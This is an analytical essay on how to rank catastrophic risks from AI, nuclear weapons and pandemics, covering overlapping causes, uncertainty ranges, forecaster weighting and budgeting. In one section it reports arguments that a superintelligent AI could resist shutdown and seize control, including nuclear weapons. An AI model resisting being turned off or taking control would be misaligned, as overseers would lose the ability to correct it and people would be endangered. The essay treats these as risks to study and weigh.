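Long also thinks AI could improve early warning. The American systems that process infrared and radar data are already highly automated, and AI could compare their results with past launches and with intelligence on an adversary's readiness. Long expects the added risk of a false alarm to be modest compared with the risk in the present system. Agahi (2026) likewise writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how officials process and verify warnings.

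One objection to using AI in nuclear decisions is that it would have little data from real crises, so a system could perform well for years and then fail in the first emergency. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) treats the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to using AI safely in these decisions.

The false-alarm tree from the section on causal models shows how gains and losses can combine. It had a 23% yearly chance of a serious false alarm, a 5% chance that the checks fail and a 2% chance that a leader then launches. Suppose AI halves the false alarms but speeds everything up so much that each of the other two failures becomes twice as likely. The yearly risk is then

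$$0.115\times0.10\times0.04=0.00046,$$

which is twice the original figure, even though the warning system has improved. If AI halved the false alarms and left people as much time as before, the risk would halve.

AI's effect on nuclear risk depends on what it is used for. The Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 specialists in February 2026, and they reached no single conclusion about whether AI makes nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous. They considered some research uses fairly safe but saw extreme risks in some decision-support uses. One panelist noted that slow communication can calm a crisis by giving diplomats time to talk.

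Powerful AI can raise the average risk of nuclear war even if it is equally likely to raise or lower that risk. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers the possibility that AI is equally likely to cut the risk tenfold or raise it tenfold. If the risk is now 1% a year, it would become either 0.1% or 10%, for an average of 5.05%. The average rises because the risk is multiplied or divided by the same factor. If AI were equally likely to add or subtract half a percentage point, the average would stay at 1%.

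AI also has mixed effects on biological risk. According to *Converging Risks*, it can help people find and modify dangerous pathogens. It can also help health officials detect an outbreak, but it may struggle to tell an engineered disease from a natural one when data are scarce.

### Whether AI is also a hazard of its own

The Federation of American Scientists emphasizes AI's effect on older risks. *Converging Risks* concludes that "AI is not currently creating entirely new categories of harm" but makes existing harms easier to cause and faster to unfold. The federation's *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) adds that AI changes how those risks interact.

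On this view, asking whether AI or nuclear weapons are more dangerous is a little like asking whether alcohol or cars kill more people, since drunk-driving deaths count toward both. AI would be dangerous mostly because it raises other risks, as nuclear proliferation does.

Rendall and colleagues think this leaves out the most important danger. They argue that a superintelligent AI system could pursue goals that harm people as a side effect, and resist attempts to turn it off. Because it would make its own choices, it would be a hazard even if every government behaved sensibly. *Converging Risks* also covers loss of control, but treats it as a different case because the AI system itself becomes the actor. It notes that deterrence and arms control depend on actors that others can identify, reassure and bargain with.

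AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that fear of AI launching weapons distracts from more realistic threats. Rendall and colleagues call any analysis that ignores loss of control "drastically incomplete". The two views are compatible if one describes present AI and the other a possible future system, but they lead to different priorities.

One way to test whether AI is a separate hazard is to ask whether an AI system could still cause a catastrophe in a world without nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens, for example by disabling food and power supplies. If it could, securing the older hazards would not be enough. The categories would still overlap, because "nuclear" describes the weapon and "AI acting alone" describes who decides to use it. An attack by an AI system that had seized nuclear weapons would fit both.

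### One set of outcomes, two rankings

Suppose an analyst gives these chances of different catastrophes happening by some date, and assumes that at most one will happen. The figures are invented. "AI acting alone" means that AI causes a catastrophe without using nuclear weapons or causing a pandemic.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe with AI as a cause | 3% |
| Nuclear catastrophe without AI | 1% |
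| Pandemic with AI as a cause | 1% |
| Pandemic without AI | 1% |
| AI acting alone | 1% |
| Any catastrophe | 7% |

Nuclear weapons lead AI by 4 points to 1 if each point is assigned to the hazard that finally kills people. If each point is instead assigned to every hazard that contributed, AI leads by 5 to 4, because it contributes to three of the nuclear points and one pandemic point as well as its own. Both counts use the same forecasts, so more accurate forecasts would not settle which count is right.

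The second count adds up to 11%, made up of 5 for AI, 4 for nuclear weapons and 2 for pandemics, although the chance of any catastrophe is only 7%. To get the true total, the analyst has to subtract the overlaps:

$$5+4+2-3-1=7.$$

Published lists can contain the same overlap. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) has separate entries for weapons of mass destruction and for AI in military decision-making, but its AI chapter names the use of AI in nuclear command systems as the most serious long-term risk. Anyone who estimated the risk from each entry and added the estimates could count the same nuclear war twice.

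The overlap could also reverse the superforecasters' 2022 ranking, which put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. If they expected AI to cause one percentage point of the nuclear risk, and had counted it only as nuclear, moving that point to AI would put AI at 3.13% and nuclear weapons at 3%.

### Four ways to assign shared risk

An analyst can count each catastrophe only under the hazard that directly does the harm, count it under every contributing cause, or divide the shared risk equally among the causes. An analyst can also estimate how much risk would disappear if a given hazard were removed. This table applies each of the four rules to the example, in percentage points. The result of the removal rule depends on how often the catastrophe would not have happened without AI.

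| Rule | AI | Nuclear weapons | Pandemics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final means | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Any contributing cause | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Removal, if AI was essential in every shared case | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Removal, if AI was essential in half of them | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Equal division | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 7 |

The **final means** rule suits people who prepare for the consequences. Someone storing food for a nuclear winter needs to know the chance of a large nuclear war, whatever starts it. The UK register largely follows this rule, since it treats AI as a chronic risk that can worsen the events the register scores. The rule is a poor guide to prevention because it leaves out AI's part in starting a war.

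Counting **any contributing cause** suits an agency that must find every way its hazard could do harm. An AI regulator should look at all five points in the example, including those that end in a nuclear war or a pandemic. But the rule counts a case fully as AI risk even when AI was only a minor influence.

It can also be hard to identify the cause of a war. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* discusses a study by Kenneth Payne in which AI models ran simulated nuclear crises. The program occasionally simulated an accident by replacing a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, which the opponent couldn't distinguish from a deliberate choice. As the post's title indicates, one can blame these accidents for most of the all-out wars. But if the models' own decisions had already brought a crisis close to war, one could reasonably blame those decisions too.

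**Removal** suits decisions about whether to ban, restrict or slow a technology. If AI was essential in every shared case, the risk would be 2% without AI, 3% without nuclear weapons and 5% without pandemics. If AI was essential in only half of them, the risk without it would be 4%, so removing nuclear weapons would help more. AI ranks first under this rule only if it was essential in more than three-quarters of the shared cases.

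Removal is also the only one of the four rules that can account for AI's benefits. Suppose AI also prevents two points of pandemic risk through better detection. The 7% doesn't include those two points, because AI prevents them. Removing AI would eliminate the five points it causes but add back the two it prevents, for a total risk of 4%. Removing nuclear weapons would then be the better choice, because it leaves 3%.

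This rule is weak because it relies on an imaginary world without the hazard. A state without nuclear weapons might start more conventional wars or build biological weapons instead. Governments can't make AI or nuclear weapons disappear, so an analyst should usually compare the risk with and without a particular policy, such as a limit on training larger AI systems.

**Equal division** suits cases where the shares must add up to the whole, such as splitting the cost of a disaster fund between two industries. It gives AI and nuclear weapons 1.5 points each from the three points they share. If every shared case needs both hazards, this matches the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing what several participants produce together. But the result depends on how the analyst divides up the causes. If all three shared points also involved a cyberattack and cyberattacks were listed separately,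 AI's total would fall from 3 to 2.5 even though the danger had not changed.

The rule also affects estimates of AI's share of all catastrophic risk, such as those from the 2026 panel. In this example, AI's share is 14% by final means, 43% by equal division and 71% by contributing cause. Forecasters who agreed on every outcome could still give very different shares if nobody told them which rule to use.

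Double counting can distort budgets as well as rankings. Suppose one program could eliminate all five points of risk involving AI, and another all four points involving nuclear weapons. Together they would eliminate six points rather than nine, because three points involve both threats and either program would eliminate those. A government that had already paid for the AI program would gain only one more point from the nuclear one.

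The largest single outcome in the example is a nuclear catastrophe with AI as a cause, so the best policy might be one that weakens the link between AI and nuclear weapons. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reports that more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a declaration in Rome in July 2026 that treats the two technologies as a joint danger. The American and Chinese presidents had earlier agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Chatham House suggests extending this agreement to every nuclear-armed state. That would address the most direct link, but a false AI-generated report could still reach the human leader who makes the final decision.

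## Ranking when the estimates are wide ranges

Even if everyone agreed on how to count shared cases, the estimates would remain uncertain, often by a factor of ten or more. The order can still be clear, just as we can know that a horse is heavier than a mouse without knowing exactly what either weighs.

### When one range lies above another

The strictest test is interval dominance. An analyst gives each hazard a lowest and a highest plausible probability, and hazard A ranks above hazard B only if A's lowest figure is higher than B's highest:

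$$\underline{P}(A)>\overline{P}(B).$$

Ord's table passes this test, since Ord's own margins of error put AI at 3.3% or more and nuclear war at 0.3% or less.

The 2022 tournament's forecasts for 2100 do not pass, if the superforecasters' and domain experts' medians mark the two ends of each range.

| Event by 2100 | AI | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13–12% | 4–8% |
| Extinction | 0.38–3% | 0.074–0.55% |

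Interval dominance can't rank AI against nuclear weapons on extinction risk because their ranges overlap slightly, although both groups put AI first. The test fails because it compares the superforecasters' figure for AI with the domain experts' figure for nuclear weapons, and neither group held both estimates.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) describes a less strict test called maximality, which compares two options under one set of assumptions at a time. Suppose the risk from nuclear weapons is 1% if civilization is resilient and 10% if it is fragile, and the risk from AI is twice as high in either case. The ranges, 1–10% and 2–20%, overlap a great deal, but AI ranks first under either assumption.

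With several hazards, the ranges may settle the order of some pairs and leave others open. Rising (2021), in *Uncertainty in Ranking*, measures the uncertainty by counting the full rankings that fit the settled pairs. AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes can be ranked in six orders. Both tournament groups put extinction from natural causes at about 0.004%, far below the ranges for AI and nuclear weapons, so natural causes come last and only two orders remain.

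These ranges cover only the groups' medians. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the tournament's AI experts gave extinction estimates from 0.25% to 12%. Almost no comparison with nuclear weapons could pass a strict test with a range that wide.

### The chance of ranking first

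Medical researchers often compare treatments whose ranges overlap by calculating rank probabilities. A computer draws a plausible value for each treatment, ranks the treatments, and repeats this thousands of times. The probability that treatment $j$ takes rank $r$ is

$$P_{jr}=\frac{\text{draws in which } j \text{ takes rank } r}{\text{all draws}}.$$

In an example from *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, a treatment comes first in 5,000 of 10,000 draws, second in 4,000 and third in 1,000. Its rank probabilities are therefore 50%, 40% and 10%.

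The chance of ranking first can mislead if analysts know much less about one hazard than about the others. Suppose the probabilities of a nuclear war and a pandemic could each be anywhere from 2% to 4%, while AI's could be anywhere from 0% to 6%. If every value in each range is equally likely and the three probabilities are independent, the results are as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
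| AI | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| Nuclear war | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| Pandemic | 28% | 44% | 28% |

All three hazards have an average probability of 3% and an average rank of second, but AI is the most likely to rank first and also the most likely to rank last. *Graphical Tools for Network Meta-Analysis in STATA* warns against ranking treatments only by their chance of being best, because this can favor treatments with little evidence behind them. A headline saying that AI is the threat most likely to rank first could likewise be true because there is little evidence behind the AI estimate.

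The simulation also has to preserve any links between the estimates. If AI is always twice as dangerous as nuclear weapons, as in the example about fragile civilizations, it should rank first in every draw. A program that drew the two figures separately would sometimes pair 2% for AI with 10% for nuclear weapons. If both assumptions were equally likely, it would rank AI first in only 75% of draws.

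Tournament participants who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons too, so an analyst sampling from the estimates should keep each person's answers together. The result would be the share of participants who put AI first, not the probability that AI is the greater threat.

### How much weight to give each group

Someone who partly trusts both groups can average their medians. Let $w$ be the weight on the domain experts, from 0 to 1, with the rest on the superforecasters. For a catastrophe by 2100, the averages in percent are

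$$\text{AI}=2.13+9.87w,\qquad \text{nuclear}=4+4w.$$

The two are equal when $w$ is about 0.32, and AI leads above that. For extinction, the averages are

$$\text{AI}=0.38+2.62w,\qquad \text{nuclear}=0.074+0.476w,$$

and AI leads at every weight.

| Weight on domain experts | AI catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe | AI extinction | Nuclear extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 4% | 0.38% | 0.07% |
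| 0.25 | 4.6% | 5% | 1.0% | 0.19% |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 6% | 1.7% | 0.31% |
| 1 | 12% | 8% | 3% | 0.55% |

The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers, which is a reason to choose a weight near 0.5 and rank AI slightly ahead of nuclear weapons for catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all of these figures, but if they had to use any, they would prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research found trained forecasters more accurate than specialists. That preference favors a lower weight, and a weight below 0.32 puts nuclear weapons first.

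Two people who trust the groups equally could also rank the threats differently because they use different kinds of average. When estimates differ by large factors, analysts often use a geometric mean, which for two equally weighted figures is the square root of their product. This gives 5.1% for an AI catastrophe and 5.7% for a nuclear one. With a geometric mean, AI ranks higher only if the domain experts get more than about 61% of the weight. For extinction, AI ranks higher with either kind of average.

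A reader might also reasonably give the domain experts more weight on AI than on nuclear weapons, because they came closer on AI progress and very few nuclear experts took part. Trusting them completely on AI and not at all on nuclear weapons gives catastrophe figures of 12% for AI and 4% for nuclear weapons. The opposite choice gives 2.13% for AI and 8% for nuclear weapons.

Weighting the two groups differently for each risk can even rank nuclear weapons above AI for extinction, since the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is lower than the experts' 0.55% for nuclear weapons. But this requires an unusual combination of at least 93% of the weight on the superforecasters for AI and at least 64% on the experts for nuclear weapons.

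Changing the weight given to each group cannot correct an error that both groups share. AI ranks above nuclear weapons at every weight if the true chance of an AI catastrophe is twice what each group estimated, and below them at every weight if it is half. The ranking for extinction is less sensitive to such errors, because it would reverse only if both groups had overstated AI risk relative to nuclear risk by a factor of more than five. That is still possible, since changing the answer format alone shifted the public's extinction estimates by a far larger factor.

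### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Ranges and weights are useful only if people can agree on what they are estimating. Analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" when people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. The British science policy researcher Andy Stirling divides incomplete knowledge into four kinds.

| | People know and agree on the possible outcomes | People don't know the outcomes or disagree about them |
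|---|---|---|
| Firm basis for probabilities | Risk | Ambiguity |
| No firm basis for probabilities | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

IAI's *It is time for the world to embrace uncertainty* uses Stirling's framework to explain that risk allows calculation, while under uncertainty people can list the possible outcomes but not how likely each one is. IDS, a British research institute, describes ambiguity as including disagreement over values and over which options to pursue. Ignorance covers surprises that nobody listed.

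Natural pandemics come closest to being a measurable risk, because health researchers have records of many outbreaks of different sizes and broadly agree on what counts as harm. The risks from engineered pandemics and laboratory accidents are much less certain. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the chance that influenza research would cause a global pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

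Nuclear war is mostly a case of uncertainty. People know what the weapons do and can list many ways a war might start, but they can't derive a reliable probability from the historical record. The dispute over famine adds uncertainty about the death toll. Nuclear war also involves some ambiguity, because supporters of deterrence see nuclear weapons partly as protection against large wars.

Loss of control over AI involves uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance. The ambiguity is about what counts as a disaster, since humans might permanently lose power without anyone being killed. To explain the ignorance, Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with a new drug. Doctors already know what liver damage looks like, so they mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. With advanced AI, researchers may not yet have thought of the harm they should look for.

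A table with one percentage for each threat hides why each estimate is uncertain, and different kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. More data can reduce uncertainty about pandemics, but it can't settle whether a peaceful loss of human power is as bad as a war.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on forecasts of extinction from AI. In their view, a forecaster can persuade a skeptic only with past cases, a reliable model or a record of good forecasts. Astronomers can use thousands of small asteroid impacts and known physics to estimate the chance of a huge one. Extinction from AI has no comparable cases or established theory, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can demonstrate skill at forecasting it.

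To support the claim about skill, they imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

These numbers are so large because very few of the questions concern rare events. A test of only rare events would need far fewer. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened, so a forecaster who said 1% for all 300 and saw none happen would look too pessimistic. Researchers could use such tests to catch people who habitually exaggerate small risks. But the tests couldn't show that someone who is good at forecasting rare storms or bank failures is also good at forecasting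 extinction from AI, so most of the objection stands.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government can legitimately limit people's freedom only if it gives them a justification they can examine, and that a forecaster's intuition doesn't provide one. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would burden identifiable people and companies. This is a strong objection to restricting AI on the basis of a probability estimate alone. It is a weaker objection to using such estimates to divide a research budget, because officials have to divide the budget somehow and the result limits nobody's freedom.

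Their doubts about the numbers also apply to their own conclusions. They write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, and one reader commented below the essay that this is also a confident prediction. Evidence too weak to support a high estimate is also too weak to support a negligible one. A ministry that ranked only threats with reliable probabilities would leave AI off its list, which would have the same effect on the budget as ranking it last.

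Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on extinction, the collapse of civilization or related disasters, and found that every source on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They rated ten kinds of method on rigor, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness for policy. No method did well on everything. Surveys that simply average expert opinions scored medium for rigor but low for handling uncertainty and for usefulness. They still want researchers to produce numbers, because setting priorities and making trade-offs between risks require them. They recommend structured methods such as Delphi, particularly for AI.

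Seth Baum, who led the study of 60 nuclear incidents, replied that the easiest methods generally give the poorest results, and that decisions only sometimes need a probability. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox accepted a trade-off between rigor and ease but thought the field could easily improve on both.

*The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019) gives examples of decisions that do and don't need numerical risk estimates. Turning off a light when leaving a room slightly reduces global warming, saves money and takes almost no effort, so nobody needs to calculate the risk first. Deciding whether to restrict AI is harder, because a restriction could prevent a catastrophe but could also give up large benefits, including ways to reduce other catastrophic risks. Baum's argument implies that estimates matter most for decisions like this one, although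 Narayanan and Kapoor trust them least there.

Defenders of forecasts reply that every decision implies a probability anyway. Suppose a government could use the same money to save 10,000 lives for certain, or to cut the chance $p$ of an AI catastrophe by one-hundredth of its current size. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, the AI measure saves more lives on average when

$$p\times0.01\times800{,}000{,}000>10{,}000,$$

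which means when $p$ is above 0.125%. A government that refuses the measure seems to think the risk is lower than that. But it might instead doubt that the measure would work, or object to how it treats people. A decision therefore reveals less about a government's beliefs than these defenders suggest.

The calculation is useful because it shows that both tournament groups could agree on this measure, even though their estimates of the risk by 2100 differ almost sixfold. Both estimates are far above 0.125%.

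Defenders also argue that nobody can criticize an unstated probability. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* cites a dispute in California, where oil companies, fishermen, environmental groups and public agencies had argued for decades over what to do with old offshore oil platforms. A model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and goals, and 20 of the 22 organizations then agreed on a plan. However, biologists and engineers can study an oil platform directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's smaller project, people stated their probabilities and assumptions about AI in great detail and still hardly changed their estimates.

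Published numbers can also hide the assumptions behind them. STEPS Centre's *Politics in the language of uncertainty* warns that interested parties have strong incentives to choose whichever assumptions produce the figure they want. A "10%" given without reasoning is hardly easier to criticize than "a serious risk". Readers can find mistakes only if the forecaster also explains the reasoning, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend.

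They also worry that someone who treats extinction as almost infinitely bad could use a tiny probability of it to justify nearly any policy. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, agree that democratic governments can't use an argument that would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They think standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to make the case for preventing catastrophes. That approach avoids treating extinction as almost infinitely bad, but governments would still need a rough probability.

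As critics argue, the forecasts alone are too weak to justify a costly restriction. They are more useful for checking whether a decision would stay the same across the whole range of estimates.

### Choosing policies without a ranking

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who challenged them added that such policies should also help if the risk is high. Researchers at RAND developed a method called robust decision-making for finding policies like these. Analysts begin with several possible policies instead of a forecast. They simulate each one in hundreds or thousands of futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and adjust it to work under those conditions. They want a policy that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any.

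Splitting a budget between threats can avoid the need to rank them. Suppose spending the whole budget on one threat cuts its risk by 10%, while spending half cuts it by 7%, because the first projects are the most effective. The table shows how many percentage points each option takes off the combined chance of an AI or nuclear catastrophe, ignoring any overlap between the two.

| Use of the budget | Superforecasters' medians | Domain experts' medians |
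|---|---|---|
| All on AI | 0.21 | 1.20 |
| All on nuclear weapons | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Split equally | 0.43 | 1.40 |

An equal split is the best of the three options under either set of forecasts, so the government doesn't have to decide which threat is greater. For extinction, the same assumptions favor spending everything on AI, because both groups estimate that its risk is about five times as high as that of nuclear war.

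A more cautious approach is to choose the option with the best worst case. Troffaes illustrates this with bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. The rule picks a bet that always pays 2.35, even though for every chance in that range, at least one other bet would pay more on average. Another drawback is that ranking threats by their highest plausible risk tends to favor whichever hazard has the widest range.

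Governments can also guarantee a minimum effort on every severe threat, such as a few specialists, an emergency plan and a research program. This suits threats where the first spending achieves the most, and it keeps some expertise available if a neglected threat grows. Officials still need to exclude far-fetched threats such as alien invasion, but a rough threshold is enough for that, and they don't need to rank the rest.

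Another option is to pay for information that could change the ranking. Suppose a government has to choose between the AI program and the nuclear one, can't split the money, and thinks each group is equally likely to be right. The AI program would cut the risk of catastrophe by an average of 0.71 percentage points and the nuclear program by 0.60, so the government would choose the AI program. If it could find out which group was right, it would choose the nuclear program in one case and the AI program in the other, for an average cut of 0.80 points. The information would therefore add 0.09 points to the average cut, preventing about 750,000 expected deaths if a catastrophe kills 800 million people.

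The same information would be worth nothing to this choice if the goal were to reduce extinction risk, because the AI program is better either way. It would also be worth nothing for catastrophe risk if the government could split the budget. Studies are worth less than perfect information because they can be wrong. The National Academies advise analysts to allow for both false alarms and missed warnings when valuing new information.

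Research on soot from burning cities could change how the risks rank for catastrophe, because a large nuclear war may kill 10% of humanity only if famine follows. A closer study of nuclear near misses, which Baum proposes as the next step for the 60 incidents, could also change the ranking. Some cases look fairly clear, such as the 2018 false alarm in Hawaii, when the state's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to correct the message. The alarm could have started a war only if someone with the authority to launch had believed it and acted on it in that time, and Baum sees no sign that anyone came close. Historians disagree about many of the other incidents, so such a study would probably narrow the range of estimates for nuclear war but not remove the uncertainty.
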